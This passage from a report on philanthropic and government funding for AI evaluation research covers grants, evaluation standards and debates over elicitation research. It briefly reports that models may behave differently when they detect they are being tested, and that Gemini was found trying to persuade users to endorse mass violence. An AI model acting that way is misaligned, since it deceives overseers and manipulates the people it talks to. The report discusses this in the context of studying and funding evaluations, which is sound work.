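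The two access grants total $11.6 million, almost twice the combined funding for the Berkeley suite and the two methodology grants. This fits the preference for access in the March 2025 post. If methodology research competed with anything for Open Philanthropy's money in this period, access is at least as plausible a competitor as benchmarks.

The competition is only partial, though, because access solves some methodological problems. A private test set is no longer fully private once a tester sends the questions to a company's servers, but an enclave could keep it private. Someone studying elicitation may also need to fine-tune a leading model, and most companies won't share the weights for that.

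### Other funders and official standards

Schmidt Sciences funded a mixed group of projects in its first round. Its 2026 funding call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has a separate heading for "Building a Science of Evaluation". This covers construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure), whether test results predict behaviour in settings such as hospitals and schools, and how to keep a test informative when developers train their models to pass it. Applicants can also study how models behave when they detect that they are being tested. Another heading covers predictions of how risky abilities grow with a model's size, computation and scaffolding.

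Unlike Open Philanthropy's call, the agenda focuses more on whether models behave safely than on what they can do. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to estimate the chance of rare failures that may never appear in a test. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that people use a million times a day. Halving that limit takes twice as many trials, so buying more test tasks is a slow way to rule out rare failures. Better methods might help more, for example by using near misses to estimate the failure rate.

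Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made three evaluation grants totaling $763,000 in early 2026 (*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to evaluate how well models manipulate people. Both were working for the EU AI Office, which was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. FAR.AI's project mainly produces tests. Apart's is harder to classify as benchmark or methods work because its team was to produce metrics for the Office within six months.

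The remaining $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members that has designed a standard format for recording evaluation results. The money pays for a public dashboard based on that format, so the grant's main product is infrastructure, but it also addresses the unrecorded test conditions that make published scores hard to compare.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release, has adopted the coalition's format. A shared format requires much less of testers than Aitchison and Ivanova's statistical models would, and this one reached a government testing team at a small fraction of the cost of a new suite. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has also issued documents on benchmark practice and on statistical models for evaluation. Official guidance may influence more testers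 than another academic paper would, though they would still need the staff and computing to follow it.

EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund, which isn't specific to evaluation and takes applications from anyone at any time. It argues that accepting applications this way "finds projects nobody thought to ask for". This could help methodologists, whom the 2023 benchmark call mostly excluded.

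### Coefficient Giving's funding in late 2026

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has closed the calls through which it made most of the traced grants. It no longer accepts expressions of interest for its 2025 evaluation call. Kang's methodology grant came through the AI governance call. That call closed on 25 January 2026, and its staff moved to looking for projects themselves, according to a copy of the notice on Granted AI, a grant directory.

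A month later Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The fund had planned to give $8 million to $10 million to projects on AI tools for forecasting and on whether models reason soundly. Coefficient Giving told applicants that it would still assess their proposals but expected to fund fewer of them than planned.

Only part of that money would have gone to evaluation. The fund was interested in how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether people are better informed after talking to it. The fund also accepted benchmarks for forecasting tools, but anyone proposing another test of forecasting accuracy had to make a strong case that it would improve on existing ones such as ForecastBench.

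Coefficient Giving still has evaluation grants running despite the closures. RAND's grant runs until about September 2028, and the Berkeley project should have more than a year and a half of funding left. But new money now seems to depend more on staff finding the right people. That should suit Kang and Hashimoto, whom the funder already knows. A statistician from another field, with a good idea and no contacts in AI safety, has fewer ways to get funding than in early 2025.

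### Whether anyone acts on the results

Some critics think the choice between benchmarks and methods hardly matters, because decision-makers won't act on either. One reader who commented on the post announcing the 2025 call described AI companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing" and argued that tests like Cybench don't lead to any conclusions relevant to decisions. The reader also denied that experts needed better measurements to know how to respond to AI.

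The person who replied for Open Philanthropy said that companies aren't the main audience for evaluations, and that companies' voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern the release of AI systems in the long term. They described Cybench and RE-Bench, METR's suite of AI research tasks, as useful but imperfect proxies that people already used in policy proposals, and conceded that such tests "will need to be harder and more robust to be relied upon".

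There is some evidence that evaluation results do change what companies do. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when they asked for the same thing directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google responded to FAR.AI's disclosure by building its own manipulation tests and cutting the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge reported this when explaining why it had funded FAR.AI, so it had a reason to emphasise the success. Retraining a model to refuse also costs a company much less than delaying a release, and the critic's doubts apply most strongly to expensive decisions.

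Governments have meanwhile given tests a more formal role. An executive order of June 2026 directs the US government to evaluate leading models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The order makes officials more likely to read the results but doesn't guarantee that a bad result would stop a release.

Even if the critic is right, what funders should do depends on why decision-makers ignore the results. If a company would release its model whatever the tests showed, neither benchmarks nor methodology research would help with that decision. If officials hesitate because estimates vary as widely as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11 hours to more than 270, better methods could make them more willing to act. If the tests are too easy to show a serious danger, funders should fund harder ones.

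### Whether elicitation research is safe to fund

Some people worry that research on post-training enhancements might be too useful to developers. A reader of *Evals projects I'd like to see* saw no obvious limit to how far such techniques could improve performance.

The reader proposed instead that researchers take an old model, apply the enhancements discovered in each later year, and record how its best score rose. Developers would learn little, because the techniques would already be public and the model out of date. Testers would still get an estimate of how quickly a model's measured abilities grow after release, which they need to decide when to retest.

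The person who replied liked the idea but pointed out that tests on leading models also show how high those models can score now, which an old model may not predict well. Coefficient Giving cites a study in which fine-tuning raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while changes to its scaffolding (the agent built around the model) made no statistically significant difference. When METR tested o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, better scaffolding helped significantly. If the effect of an enhancement varies this much between models, an estimate from an old one could make a safety margin far too small.

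Coefficient Giving's forecasting team considered a similar worry about its own call, since new benchmarks and training data could also help developers. It judged that the work would probably do more good than harm, because the sums were modest and the projects wouldn't improve models in general. It also defined the call to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities. That last argument doesn't apply to elicitation research on agents, which is designed to find ways to make them perform better.

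A more relevant point is that outsiders might not speed developers up much. AI companies already have strong reasons to improve their models after training, and they have more computing power than most grantees. If an outside group's technique might still help developers, the group could publish how much it raised a score and share the exact technique only with trusted testers. A government institute could then account for that increase in its own results, although other researchers would find it harder to check the claim.
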